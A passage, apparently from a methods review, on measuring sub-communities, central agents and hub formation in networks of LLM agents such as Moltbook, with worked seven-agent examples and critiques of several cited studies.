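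Comparing a detected division with random divisions of the same network is also a weak test. McDiarmid and Skerman show that a random division has an expected modularity (Q) below zero, so almost any optimised division will score higher.

Modularity can also miss real groups, especially small ones in large networks. Fortunato and Barthélemy describe a ring of thirty groups of five. Members of each group are all tied to one another, and a single tie connects each group to the next. Keeping the thirty groups separate gives a modularity of 0.876, but merging neighbouring groups into fifteen pairs gives 0.888, so an algorithm that maximises modularity should merge them.

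This happens because of the chance term. In a large network, two small groups have such a small share of all tie ends that the number of ties expected between them by chance is below one. A single real tie exceeds that number and so favours merging them. Two equal groups with one tie between them, and one tie each to the rest of the network, merge when each has fewer than about √(L/2) internal ties, where L is the total number of ties in the network. For the 108,512 connected pairs in Price and colleagues' comment network, the threshold is about 233. Two groups of 22 agents in which every pair of members had exchanged comments would each have 231 internal ties and could be merged into one.

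A resolution parameter, γ, partly remedies this by multiplying the chance term. Values above 1 give more, smaller groups. Price and colleagues set γ to 2 because the standard value gave a few huge groups, and they recommend testing other values in future work. Scores computed at different values of γ are not comparable. Another option is to inspect Louvain's earlier passes. On the ring of thirty groups, the first pass finds all thirty and the second merges them.

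A single tie can also change which communities are detected. McDiarmid and Skerman describe two equal groups connected by one tie, where adding or deleting that tie determines whether the best division separates them. Deleting one tie from a network of *m* ties changes the best Q only slightly, by less than 2/*m*, so a study can measure Q quite precisely and still be wrong about which agents belong together. The choice of algorithm adds to this uncertainty. Li and colleagues found 18 communities with one method and 109 with another on the same Moltbook network.

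### Comparison with rewired networks

A fairer test asks whether the observed Q is higher than the best Q of comparable networks without groups. "Comparable" should at least mean that every agent keeps its number of ties. *Configuring Random Graph Models with Fixed Degree Sequences* (2016) traces the standard method, the double edge swap, back to 1891. It works like this:

1. Pick two ties at random, say AB and FG.
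2. Exchange their ends, which gives AG and BF. Skip the swap if it would tie an agent to itself or repeat an existing tie.
3. Repeat this many times, until little of the original pattern is left.
4. Run the same algorithm on the rewired network, with the same settings, and record its best Q.
5. Do all of this for, say, a thousand rewired networks, and count how many score at least as high as the real one.

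The single swap in the example already destroys both triangles. Every agent keeps the same number of ties, but the best Q drops from 0.37 to 0.15.

One rewired network is only one draw, but exactly 460 networks give the seven agents the same degrees as in the example, and all of them can be checked. The best division scores 0.29 or less in 360 of them, 0.37 in another 90, including the original, and 0.47 in the remaining ten. So 100 of the 460, or 22 per cent, score at least as high as the original network with its two obvious triangles. By the usual 5 per cent standard, chance could readily produce the sub-communities in the example. A network this small would need a more extreme pattern to pass.

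Passing the test shows that the ties cluster more than the agents' activity would explain. *Testing Central Structure for Complex Networks* (2026) makes a similar point about tests for a central core, where rejecting this null model indicates more than a few high-degree nodes. But neither rewiring nor shuffling names on a finished network corrects for shared schedules or forums. For a directed network, the swaps should also preserve how many ties each agent sends and how many it receives.

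A network can have much higher modularity than random networks even when its groups have no real boundaries. Imagine 200 agents in a circle, each in contact with the five nearest on either side. The best division cuts the circle into about eight arcs and has a modularity of about 0.76, by Guimerà and colleagues' formula for such lattices, compared with about 0.3 for random networks of the same density. Yet moving all the boundaries one place round gives an equally good division. The agents have neighbourhoods but no separate communities, and only a check on whether membership is stable would reveal this.

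### Block models

A stochastic block model assumes that each agent belongs to a block and that the probability of a tie forming between two agents depends only on their blocks. Researchers can use the model to generate a network with known groups. Papachristou and Yuan generated the starting network for one experiment this way, with two blocks, a 50 per cent chance of a tie within a block and a 10 per cent chance between blocks.

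Researchers can also use the model to detect groups, by working backwards from the observed ties to the blocks and probabilities that best explain them. Adding blocks never makes the best fit worse, so the method must also penalize complexity, for example by averaging over all possible assignments and probabilities instead of taking only the best. Researchers can then infer the number of blocks as well, and the result may be a single block, which means there are no groups.

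In the seven-agent network, a two-block model that separates either triangle from the other four agents makes the observed ties about 68 times as probable as a one-block model does, if all tie probabilities are equally likely beforehand. But there are 63 ways to split seven agents in two, and most of them fit the ties poorly. Averaged over all 63, the two-block model makes the ties only about 2.8 times as probable as the one-block model does. This is weak evidence for two groups, much like the result of the rewiring test.

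The basic block model assumes that members of a block have similar numbers of ties, so in a network with strong hubs it may group agents by popularity. Versions that correct for degree avoid this. Ties that form because two agents share a contact also violate the model's assumptions and can look like blocks. *Evaluating Overfit and Underfit in Models of Network Community Structure* (2018) compares 16 methods and cites a theorem that no method can be best on every network. Agreement between a block model and a modularity method is more reassuring than either result alone, provided the modularity score is also higher than in the rewired networks.

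### The same group or a similar division

A sub-community in one time window may be gone in the next. To find out, researchers usually detect groups in each window separately and then match them by how many members they share. The most common measure is the Jaccard index:

J = members in both groups / members in either group

In the example, Monday's groups are ABCD and EFG, and Tuesday's are ABC and DEFG, because D's only contact changes from C to E. ABCD and ABC share three members out of four in total, so J = 3/4 = 0.75. EFG and DEFG also score 0.75. Both groups have therefore persisted, and D has moved from the first to the second.

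Suppose that on Wednesday the ties have the same shape as on Tuesday, but the agents have traded places and the groups are AEF and BCDG. The best match for ABC is BCDG, with J = 2/5 = 0.4, and Tuesday's other group has no match above 0.4 either. Tuesday's groups have not lasted, but this change can't be detected from Q or the group sizes, because Q is 0.49 on all three days and every day has one group of three and one of four.

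Researchers must set a threshold above which a group counts as continuing, as in the method that *Incorporating Text Analysis into Evolution of Social Groups in Blogosphere* (2013) describes. In a small society, groups can pass a threshold of 0.5 by chance. If the seven agents were split at random into a group of three and a group of four, ABC would find a match of 0.5 or more in 17 out of 35 cases. Researchers therefore need a chance baseline for overlap, which they can get by shuffling the agents' names within each window while keeping the group sizes.

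Matching can also be ambiguous when groups split or merge. Palla, Barabási and Vicsek (2007), in *Quantifying social group evolution*, used a different detection method, clique percolation, which joins small, fully connected sets that overlap in all but one member. With sets of three, the method finds the groups ABC and EFG in the example and places D in neither, which seems right. It also allows an agent to belong to several groups. To follow groups over time, they merged the networks of two consecutive windows, detected groups in the combined network, and matched the earlier and later groups that fell inside the same combined group, starting with the largest overlap. *Community Evolution* (2016) notes that Palla and colleagues did not explain how to match a group that overlaps equally with two successors.

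Gradual turnover raises a harder problem. Suppose a group of four replaces its longest-standing member in every window. Each version shares three members with the one before, so J = 3/5 = 0.6 every time, and the group always passes a threshold of 0.5. After four windows, none of the original members remain. *Graphical Analysis of Social Group Dynamics* (2013) asks whether two such groups with no common members are still the same community. A human club or company often is, because its name, rules and premises outlast its members. For a group of agents, the answer depends on whether something comparable carries over, such as a shared workspace or notes in memory. A study of lasting relationships between particular agents should count the group as new once all its members have been replaced.

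Palla and colleagues measured how long a group lasts and its stationarity, which is the average overlap in its membership from one time step to the next. In the two networks of people they studied, small groups lasted longest when their membership hardly changed, though this may not hold for agents. The two measures still suit agent societies well, because together they distinguish a group that keeps the same agents from one that persists while its members change.

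### What a study should report

Readers can judge a claim about sub-communities only if the study gives at least the following:

- What counts as a tie, whether ties have weights and directions, and how long each time window is.
- The algorithm, the resolution setting and the number of runs, along with the sizes of the groups. The number of groups alone can mislead: in Price and colleagues' shared-forum network, one of 79 groups held 7,291 of the 9,999 agents.
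- The best Q of many rewired networks next to the observed one, with a statement of what the rewiring kept fixed. A block model that could have returned a single group may serve instead.
- How far the membership changes between runs and settings. *Beyond one-to-one mappings*, a study of brain lesions and their symptoms, is a good model here. It repeated Louvain 100 times at each of seven resolution settings between 0.5 and 2.0, and measured how well the divisions agreed.
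- For any claim that groups last, the overlap between consecutive windows and between the first and last, compared with the overlap expected by chance.
- Whether the groups coincide with anything the designers supplied, such as personas, underlying models, forums or waking times.

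## Central members: what they are and how they are measured

Finding the central agents in a network requires a separate analysis from dividing it into groups. Researchers call an agent central for at least four reasons: it receives a lot of attention, it sends a lot of messages, it connects groups that have little other contact, or it changes what other agents do. An agent may do only some of these, so each needs its own measure. Researchers can measure the first three from a message log alone. To find out whether an agent changes what others do, they also have to compare the others' behaviour before and after contact with it.

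### Five measures on seven agents

An agent's in-degree is the number of agents that have written to it, and its out-degree is the number it has written to. In the seven-agent example, C and E have an in-degree of 3, D and G have 1, and the others have 2. Every agent has an out-degree of 2, so out-degree does not distinguish them. Counting messages gives a finer ranking. E receives the most, with 10, while A and B send the most, with 8 each. Li and colleagues divide each degree by the number of other agents, which makes networks of different sizes easier to compare. C's in-degree of 3 becomes 3/6, or 0.5.

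Betweenness measures how often an agent lies on the shortest route between two others:

betweenness of v = the sum over all pairs s, t of (shortest paths from s to t through v) / (all shortest paths from s to t)

If a pair has two equally short routes and only one runs through v, the pair adds a half to v's betweenness. If direction is ignored, A, B and C can reach E, F and G only through D, so D connects 3 × 3 = 9 of the 15 pairs that the other six agents form. C has three ties and connects 2 × 4 = 8 pairs, because A and B can reach D, E, F and G only through C. E also connects 8, and the remaining agents connect none. D therefore has the highest betweenness, even though it has only two ties, fewer than C or E.

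Taking message direction into account changes the ranking because C never wrote to D. Of the 30 ordered pairs of other agents, 9 now depend on D and 10 on E, because F and G need E to reach the other four agents and D needs E to reach F and G. Betweenness counts possible routes without considering when messages were sent, so it includes routes through D even though the order of the messages in this example prevented any news from passing through D.

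Eigenvector centrality gives an agent more credit for contacts that are themselves central. Each agent's score, x, satisfies

λ × x = the sum of its contacts' scores

where λ is the same constant for every agent (the largest eigenvalue of the table of ties). The definition looks circular, but a simple procedure solves it. Give every agent a score of 1, replace each score with the sum of the contacts' scores, rescale, and repeat until the scores settle. After one round, C and E have 3 and the others 2, which are just their degrees. After two, D has caught up with C and E at 6, because both its contacts are well connected, and the others have 5. The scores eventually settle at 1 for C and E, 0.85 for D and 0.74 for the rest.

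Eigenvector centrality can mislead in a directed network, because an agent that nobody writes to scores zero and so adds nothing to the scores of the agents it writes to. Ting, Minetaki and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis*, found that most agents in their sample had eigenvector scores near zero while a few scored high, and concluded that an elite core held the influence. But their network of roughly 380 agents had 366 strongly connected components (sets of agents that can all reach one another along directed ties), so hardly any agents could reach each other in both directions. If the calculation followed the direction of ties, many of the scores near zero may simply reflect that.

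PageRank avoids the problem by giving every agent a small basic score. For n agents and the usual setting of 0.85,

PR(v) = 0.15/n + 0.85 × the sum of PR(u)/out-degree(u) over all agents u that wrote to v

An agent's PageRank is the share of time a hypothetical reader would spend at that agent while moving from one agent to another. At each step, the reader usually moves to one of the agents that the current agent has written to, but 15 per cent of the time the reader jumps to an agent at random.

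The table ignores direction for betweenness and eigenvector centrality and uses it for the other measures.

| Agent | In-degree | Out-degree | Betweenness | Eigenvector | PageRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.74 | 0.205 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.74 | 0.205 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 8/15 | 1 | 0.227 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 9/15 | 0.85 | 0.074 |
| E | 3 | 2 | 8/15 | 1 | 0.123 |
| F | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.74 | 0.101 |
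| G | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.74 | 0.064 |

C and E each hear from three agents, but C's PageRank is nearly twice E's. A, B and C write to nobody outside their triangle, so a reader who arrives there through D can leave only by a random jump. Even A and B outrank E, although fewer agents write to them. Members of a clique who write only to each other can therefore have a high PageRank even if few outsiders write to them.

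### The busy bot, the early arrival and the one-day star

Suppose an eighth agent, H, comments on everyone and gets no reply. It has the highest out-degree, 7, and an in-degree of 0. Its PageRank is the lowest possible, about 0.02, and its directed betweenness is zero because no route leads into it. But if a researcher ignores direction, H provides a shortcut between most of the others. Its betweenness is then the highest in the network, at 10.5 out of 21 pairs, while D's drops to 0.5.

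Using directed ties doesn't fully solve this, because a bot that writes to many agents needs only a few replies to have high betweenness. Li and colleagues found a Moltbook account called FinallyOffline that had written to 16,766 agents, more than any other account. Their degree figures imply that only 113 agents had written to it, and it was not among the 15 agents with the highest in-degree. Yet it had the highest betweenness in the network, since any agent that wrote to it was two steps away from about three quarters of the others. Across the site, betweenness had a rank correlation of 0.90 with out-degree but only 0.60 with in-degree, so high betweenness there is mostly a sign of a prolific commenter.

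Agents that send a lot do not reliably get more attention. Li and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.21 between in-degree and out-degree, and Ting and colleagues found one of 0.25 between an agent's number of posts and its number of followers. One account, SelfOrigin, had written to two agents but heard from 752, which put it seventh by PageRank.

Ranking agents by total contacts favors those that joined early, because they have had more time to collect them. An agent that gains 10 contacts a day for 20 days has 200, while a newcomer that gains 20 a day for five days has 100. Contacts per day since joining is a fairer measure, although the newcomer may be gaining faster only because the society has grown. Comparing agents that joined on the same day avoids both problems.

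Totals also hide short bursts. An agent that receives 100 comments in one day and none for the next nine has the same ten-day total as an agent that receives ten a day. A researcher can tell them apart by ranking the agents separately in each time window and counting how often each one reaches the top.

### Attention and influence

An agent that attracts many comments may still have no effect on those who comment. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* tested for such an effect on Moltbook. Whenever an agent commented on someone else's post, the researchers compared that post with about 20 posts the agent had written before commenting and about 20 it wrote afterwards. If the post had influenced the agent, the agent's later posts should have been closer to it in meaning than the earlier ones. On average they were no closer, and the changes were similar for random posts from the same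 day that the agent had not commented on.

This is good evidence that commenting usually doesn't change what an agent writes about. It is weaker evidence about central agents, because the average covers all comments and could hide a few influential authors. The test would also miss an agent that persuaded others to install a tool but not to write about it.

The same researchers published 45 posts written as if by a newcomer, asking which accounts to follow, what to read or what the community was like. Only 15 received any comments, and only one received valid recommendations. This may mean that the site's most commented-on accounts are not widely known by name, but the unanswered posts may also have gone unread.

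### How unequal a whole network is

The Gini coefficient summarises how unequally the agents share something, such as the messages they receive. With the agents sorted from the lowest count to the highest, and x as the count of the agent in place i,

G = the sum of (2i − n − 1) × x, divided by (n × the sum of x)

The Gini coefficient G is 0 if all agents have the same count and close to 1 if one agent in a large network has the entire total. The agents in the example received 1, 2, 5, 7, 7, 9 and 10 messages. Multiplying these counts by −6, −4, −2, 0, 2, 4 and 6 and adding the products gives 86. Dividing by 7 × 41 = 287 gives G = 0.30.

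Very different networks can have almost the same Gini coefficient. For example, suppose two societies each have 100 agents and a total of 200 messages. In the first, one agent receives 101 messages and every other agent receives one. In the second, half the agents receive four messages each and the rest receive none.

| | One agent receives 101 | Half the agents receive 4 each |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | 0.495 | 0.500 |
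| Share of the top 1 per cent | 50.5% | 2% |

Only one of these societies has a hub, and the share of the top 1 per cent reveals it.

The Gini coefficient also depends on which agents are counted. Leaving out those that received nothing lowers the second society's coefficient from 0.5 to 0. Chance also produces some inequality. If 100 messages go to 100 agents at random, the Gini coefficient averages about 0.52. Researchers therefore need to compare a high value in a network with few messages against the value expected by chance, as they do with modularity.

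The share held by a fixed number of agents is hard to compare between networks of different sizes. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* tracked the share of PageRank held by the top one, three, five and ten agents each day, and interpreted its sharp fall after the first few days as a sign that influence had spread out. But the first day's network had only 19 agents, so the top ten had to hold at least 53 per cent. A week later there were 23,262 agents, and the minimum was 0.04 per cent. Part of the fall was therefore bound to happen as the site grew.

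Other measures identify a central set of agents. A network's k-core is the set left after repeatedly removing every agent with fewer than k remaining ties, until there are none left to remove. All seven agents in the example are in the 2-core. There is no 3-core, because removing the agents with two ties leaves C and E with no ties.

Li and colleagues found a 49-core on Moltbook, a group of 140 agents that each have at least 49 ties within the group. FinallyOffline was also in it. They described the group as the stable core of a core-periphery structure, which goes too far because any network with ties has an innermost k-core, and one snapshot cannot show stability. The measure counts ties sent as well as received, so an agent can get into the core largely by writing to its members.

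A core-periphery fit tests the idea more directly. In the ideal pattern, core agents have ties to everyone and peripheral agents have no ties to one another. The researcher tries different sets of agents as the core and, for each set, calculates the correlation between the ideal and actual ties across all pairs. A star, in which all the other agents have a tie only to one central agent, scores a perfect 1. In the seven-agent network, the best core is C and E. It scores only 0.36, and the two agents have no tie to each other, so the network is better described as two groups and a bridge.

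### Straight lines and power laws

Studies of hubs often describe degrees as following a power law, in which the share of agents with degree k is proportional to k to the power of −α, with α typically between 2 and 3. If α is 2.5, agents with degree 100 are about 316 times rarer than agents with degree 10, and agents with degree 1,000 are rarer than agents with degree 100 by the same factor. Such a network is called scale-free because this ratio is the same at every scale.

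Taking logarithms gives

log(share) = constant − α × log(k)

so a power law appears as a straight line on a chart with logarithmic axes. It is tempting to reason backwards from a straight line to a power law, and Ting and colleagues call the follower counts on Moltbook a power law on the basis of a plot.

But other distributions look straight too. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, drew 100 values from each of three distributions: a power law, a log-normal (in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve) and an exponential (in which very large values are much rarer). All three looked roughly straight. Fitting a line is also a poor way to estimate α. With 10,000 values and a true α of 2.5, a line fitted to the histogram gave an estimate of 1.5.

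Clauset and colleagues recommend three steps instead:

1. Estimate α and the lowest degree, k-min, from which the power law holds. For degrees, a good approximation is α = 1 + n / (the sum of ln(k/(k-min − ½))), taken over the n agents with at least k-min ties. The best k-min is the one that brings the fitted curve closest to the data.
2. Measure the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the data and the fitted power law. Then generate many artificial data sets from the fitted power law, fit each one afresh and measure its gap. Reject the power law if no more than 10 per cent of the artificial gaps are larger than the real one.
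3. Check whether a log-normal, an exponential or another alternative makes the data more probable than the power law does.

Passing the second step only means that the data are consistent with a power law. With 100 values or fewer, the test typically failed to reject any of the three distributions, so data from a society of fifty agents can't establish a power law. In a demanding test, Clauset and colleagues needed about 1,000 values above k-min to estimate k-min accurately.

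*Scale-free networks are rare* (Broido and Clauset, 2019) applied such tests to 928 network data sets from many fields. It found that 4 per cent met its strictest standard for a scale-free network and 49 per cent met none of its standards. A log-normal distribution fitted at least as well as a power law in 88 per cent of cases. Social networks were at best weakly scale-free.

Critics replied that these tests are too strict. They use "scale-free" to describe what a network would approach if it kept growing in the same way, so a finite network can fail the test because of random fluctuations. *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019) examined how the degree distribution changes in smaller samples of a network's nodes, and found that in many networks it changes as it should in a scale-free one.

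Holme (2019), in *Rare and everywhere*, describes two camps, one concerned with ideal infinite networks and the other with real finite ones. He sides with those who care more about whether a distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that very large values are fairly common, than about whether a power law fits it. This seems right for agent societies, because a few agents with far more ties than the rest are hubs whichever curve fits best. Even a confirmed power law would be weak evidence of how the hubs arose. Broido and Clauset point out that several processes can produce a power law, and that some versions of preferential attachment, the best-known proposed explanation, don't produce one.

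### Whether the same agents stay central

To check whether hubs keep their places, a researcher can rank the agents in two time windows and calculate Spearman's rank correlation. If no agents share a rank, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (the sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

where d is the difference between an agent's two ranks. It is 1 if the order stays the same, about 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and −1 if the order reverses.

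Hubs are few, so they have little effect on a rank correlation that covers all agents. Suppose the top five of 100 agents trade places with the next five and nobody else moves. The correlation is still above 0.99, although every agent in the top five is new. If the top five stay put and the other 95 are shuffled, the correlation drops to about 0.14. A study should therefore also report turnover at the top, which is the share of top agents in one window that drop out of the top in the next. Turnover is 100 per cent in the first case and zero in the second.

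Agents that leave complicate both measures. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that 92.7 per cent of Moltbook's agents became inactive within a 40-day window. The true figure may be lower, because an agent that posts once a week could count as inactive if it didn't post in the last two days. Still, comparing only the agents present in both windows would exclude most of the population, including any hub that had left, and make the ranking look more stable than it was. Giving the missing agents a score of zero keeps the lost hubs in the comparison but creates many tied ranks. Reporting both versions makes the results easier to judge.

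The evidence that no agent stayed dominant on Moltbook comes from *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* The researchers ranked the agents in each day's network by PageRank, found the largest drop between consecutive scores, and counted every agent above it as a "supernode". There were never more than nine supernodes, and their identities varied from day to day.

The rule may exaggerate turnover. There is always a largest drop in scores, so the method identifies supernodes even on a day when no agent stands out. If the three leading agents have similar scores, a small change can move the largest drop from below the third to below the first, and two agents lose their supernode label even though the ranking is unchanged. The study gives no rank correlation or turnover rate for these agents. Its data also end on February 8, less than two weeks after the site's launch, so they cannot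 show whether lasting hubs formed later.

### Elected leaders

An agent can be central in the network without holding an office (a formal role with set powers), and vice versa. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) measured the network positions of agents that ran for office. The agents shared a stock of fish that regrew after each catch, and the group failed if it ran the stock down too far.

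Most groups had eight agents, four of them voters and four of them candidates. The researchers gave each candidate one of these attitudes:

- **Altruistic:** it helps others even at its own expense.
- **Prosocial:** it wants both itself and others to do well.
- **Individualistic:** it cares only about its own catch.
- **Competitive:** it wants to do better than the others.

A balanced group had one candidate of each type. A group that leaned competitive had one prosocial, two individualistic and one competitive candidate.

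In each of up to six cycles, the candidates proposed policies and the voters elected one candidate. Every agent then decided privately how much to catch. The winner saw the true catches, wrote a report on them and opened a discussion of up to 50 turns. Faulkner and colleagues ran each condition ten times with each of three models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Across all the experiments, groups with an elected leader survived more than twice as long as groups without leaders. Altruistic and prosocial candidates won most of the votes, and competitive ones often received none.

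To measure the candidates' positions, the researchers built a directed network from the discussions. Each time one agent named another or nominated it to speak next, they added 1 to the weight of the tie from the speaker to that agent. For betweenness, they set each tie's length to 1 divided by its weight, so more frequent contact meant a shorter distance.

| Measure | Groups | Result | Significant? |
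|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted in-degree | Balanced | Prosocial 82.60, competitive 63.40 | No |
| Betweenness | Balanced | No type clearly ahead | No |
| Eigenvector centrality | Leaning competitive | Individualistic 0.37 to 0.44, higher than prosocial | Yes, p < 0.05 |

Faulkner and colleagues conclude that the losing candidates remained part of the discussion, and that others named and nominated them about as often as the winners. The first claim is convincing, since candidates with an in-degree of 63 were far from isolated. The second is unconvincing because the prosocial candidates' in-degree was 30 per cent higher, and with ten runs per condition a real difference of that size could easily fail to reach significance.

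The one significant result also calls for caution. It comes from one type of group and one of several measures. Those groups had two individualistic candidates, which could have raised each other's scores by naming one another. Betweenness also means little here, because everyone takes part in the same discussion and nobody needs a go-between.

Agents can also mention another agent to complain about it. In balanced groups running on GPT-4o with instructions to be honest, competitive candidates caught 11.5 units per cycle and prosocial ones 4.7. The winner's report drew on everyone's true catch, so the others had good reason to name the agents that took too much. Some of the losers' centrality may therefore reflect notoriety rather than respect, and we can't tell the two apart by counting names.

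The comparison is also between types of candidate, not between agents in and out of office. A prosocial agent may be central because it won, because winners open the discussion, or because of how its persona makes it talk. Comparing each agent's cycles in office with its cycles out of office would separate the effect of the persona from that of the office. Letting a randomly chosen agent open each discussion would then show how much of the office's effect comes from speaking first.

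## Preference for popular agents and how it creates hubs

Centrality measures can identify hubs but cannot explain how they form. The best-known explanation is preferential attachment, the tendency of new ties to go to agents that already have many. An agent that gets slightly ahead attracts more ties, which then attract still more. Researchers were using this idea long before language models to explain why a few web pages and scientific papers collect so many of the links and citations.

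In the simplest version, a newcomer picks one contact from a list. Its probability of picking an agent with k ties is proportional to k^μ:

probability = k^μ / (the sum of k^μ over all agents on the list)

The exponent μ sets how much popularity counts. Suppose the four agents on the list have 1, 1, 2 and 6 ties.

| Agent's ties | Chance at μ = 0 | Chance at μ = 1 | Chance at μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
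| 1 | 25% | 10% | 2.4% |
| 1 | 25% | 10% | 2.4% |
| 2 | 25% | 20% | 9.5% |
| 6 | 25% | 60% | 85.7% |

At μ = 2, for example, the sum is 1 + 1 + 4 + 36 = 42, so the most popular agent has a 36/42 chance of being picked. If μ is very large, the newcomer almost always picks the most popular agent on the list.

The turning point is μ = 1. The most popular agent in this group holds 60 per cent of the ties. At μ = 1, it also has a 60 per cent chance of getting the next tie, so its share stays the same on average. At μ = 2, its chance is higher than its share, so its lead tends to widen. At μ = 0, its chance is lower, and the other agents' shares gradually catch up.

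### From single choices to whole networks

In *Organization of Growing Random Networks*, Krapivsky and Redner calculated what happens when newcomers arrive one at a time and each links to one existing node. Their formulas give the following results for 10,000 agents.

| μ | Resulting network | Ties of the largest hub |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Random choices; agents with k + 1 ties are half as common as agents with k | About 13 |
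| Between 0 and 1 | Larger hubs, but very large ones stay rare | Between 13 and 140 |
| 1 | A scale-free network, with a power-law exponent of 3 | About 140 |
| Above 1 | One agent eventually has a tie to almost every other | Towards 10,000 |

Agents that join early end up with more ties even at μ = 0, when newcomers ignore popularity. In the network of 10,000 agents, the tenth to arrive then has about 8 ties on average and the 5,000th has fewer than 2. At μ = 1, the averages are about 32 and 1.4. The fact that an early agent has many ties is therefore weak evidence that agents prefer popular ones.

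It is also hard to estimate μ from the finished network. Krapivsky and Redner note that the distribution of ties changes little as μ goes from 0.9 to 1. *Scale-free networks as preasymptotic regimes of superlinear preferential attachment* (2008) argues that a network with μ slightly above 1 can look scale-free over a vast range of sizes before a single hub dominates. Researchers who stop an experiment at a few thousand agents could easily confuse these cases. It is safer to estimate μ from newcomers' choices, by recording which agents were on each newcomer's list, how many ties each agent had and whom the newcomer picked.

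### GPT-3.5 chooses its friends

In *Emergence of Scale-Free Networks in Social Interactions among Large Language Models* (2023), De Marzo, Pietronero and Garcia tested whether language models make choices of this kind. They added GPT-3.5-turbo agents one at a time, told each that it was a user of an online social network, and showed it a list of all existing users. The new agent then named a fixed number of them as its contacts, and the ties formed immediately.

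Each user had a random three-character name. The code shuffled the list before every choice, so no user gained from being at the top. The newcomers had the same information as nodes in the Barabási–Albert model, the standard model of preferential attachment. That model uses a formula with μ = 1 to make the choice, but here no formula set the language model's choice.

The researchers either showed or hid each user's number of friends, and either kept the names fixed or reshuffled them among the users before each choice. Reshuffling changed only the names, not the users' ties.

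| | Friend counts shown | Friend counts hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Names fixed | A handful of users get nearly all the ties | Some users get far more ties than others, regardless of age |
| Names reshuffled | A few large hubs, mostly older users | A random network without large hubs |

When names were fixed and counts were hidden, newcomers could not tell who was popular, yet a few users still became far more popular than the rest, rather like in a real online network. This was surprising because the network should have been random. Preferential attachment could not explain the result, because users that joined late were as likely to be popular as early ones.

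The cause was GPT-3.5's bias towards certain names, which may come from letter strings common in its training text. Every newcomer ran on the same model and shared this bias, so the extra ties kept going to the same few users.

Reshuffling the names among users stopped the benefits of this bias from accumulating, though the bias itself remained. If the model picks one name ten times as often as any other, a user who keeps that name has the advantage in every round, whereas reshuffling among 1,000 users gives each user the name about once in 1,000 rounds. The hubs disappeared when the researchers reshuffled the names and hid the counts, which is strong evidence that the names had produced them.

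When names were reshuffled and counts were visible, the hubs could not have come from names, so this condition is the proper test of preferential attachment. It is also less realistic, since agents in most societies keep their names.

For the network with reshuffled names and visible counts, De Marzo and colleagues fitted a power law with an exponent α of 1.93 ± 0.12. They concluded that μ was about 1, as in human online networks.

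The fitted exponent doesn't support that conclusion well. According to Krapivsky and Redner, a rule strictly proportional to the number of ties gives an exponent of 3, so GPT-3.5's network had more very large hubs than that rule would produce. Rules that become proportional only for agents with many ties can give any exponent above 2, and the margin of error around 1.93 includes such values. But an exponent of 2 or less can't hold as the network keeps growing, because it implies that the average number of ties rises without limit, whereas each newcomer in this experiment added the same number.

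De Marzo and colleagues also estimated the choice probabilities more directly. They compared successive snapshots of the network to see how often newcomers linked to users with a given number of friends, then summed these probabilities from the lowest degree to the highest. If μ is 1, the running total should grow with the square of the degree, and the curve came closer to this shape as the network grew. This is better evidence than the fitted exponent, but the researchers judged the curve's shape from a plot and did not estimate μ. A value somewhat above 1 would also fit the unusually large hubs.

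### When a number is all the agent sees

Later models favoured popular agents more strongly. In *Homophily-induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-based Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025) used Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 4 Scout to grow networks to 1,500 members, then compared them with networks grown by fixed rules. When newcomers saw only how many ties each candidate had, the networks resembled those grown by always picking the most popular candidates more than those grown with μ = 1. Papachristou and Yuan likewise got star-shaped networks when they showed agents only tie counts.

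Mehdizadeh and Hilbert suggest that the models may be drawn to popular members or may simply be using the only information they have. The second explanation seems at least as likely. If a prompt lists random names with a number next to each and asks for a selection, the obvious approach is to sort by the number. A high μ in such an experiment may therefore be weak evidence of how the same model would choose among agents whose messages it had read.

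Hubs were also larger when newcomers saw a random sample of 50 existing members rather than 10, because a longer list shows each member to more newcomers. Suppose every newcomer picked a particular founding member whenever it appeared on the list. By the time the network reached 1,500 members, that founder would have about 60 ties with lists of 10, about 220 with lists of 50, and 1,499 with a complete list. The designers' choice of a complete list over lists of 10 would therefore make the largest possible hub 25 times bigger, even if the agents' preference stayed the same.

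### Agents that pitch to one another

Unlike the experiments discussed so far, one published in July 2026 let agents refuse a tie. Its agents had to answer questions together, and each held only one of five text snippets relevant to the question. To pass on its information, an agent had to persuade another to communicate with it.

The researchers divided the agents into two types, R and B, which differed in their underlying model, their role, or both. Each run started with two agents of each type and lasted 100 steps. At each step, one of three events took place.

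| Event | Chance per step | Who proposes | Who accepts or refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A newcomer seeks contact | 25% | The newcomer | An existing agent |
| An existing agent approaches a newcomer | 25% | An existing agent | The newcomer |
| Existing agents make contact | 50% | An existing agent | Another existing agent |

The proposer wrote a paragraph arguing that it was worth communicating with. It also requested a number of tokens (the units of text a model processes), a number of rounds of exchange and a level of reasoning effort. The other agent read the pitch and the proposer's snippet, then refused or granted up to the amounts requested. Its prompt told it to decide by how reliable the proposer seemed. After each step, the code rescaled the amounts so that every step added the same total to the network.

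The researchers describe a test bed of 100 agents. But at their default settings, a newcomer arrives in only half the steps, so a run of 100 steps would end with about 54 agents.

To predict the outcome, they used a mean-field theory, which ignores individual agents and follows each type's average share. Let Θ be type R's share of all communication so far, with one value for sending and another for receiving. Let F(Θ) be the share that R can expect in the next step, given its present share. If F(Θ) is higher than Θ, R's overall share rises, and if it is lower, the share falls. The process settles where the two are equal:

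Θ* = F(Θ*)

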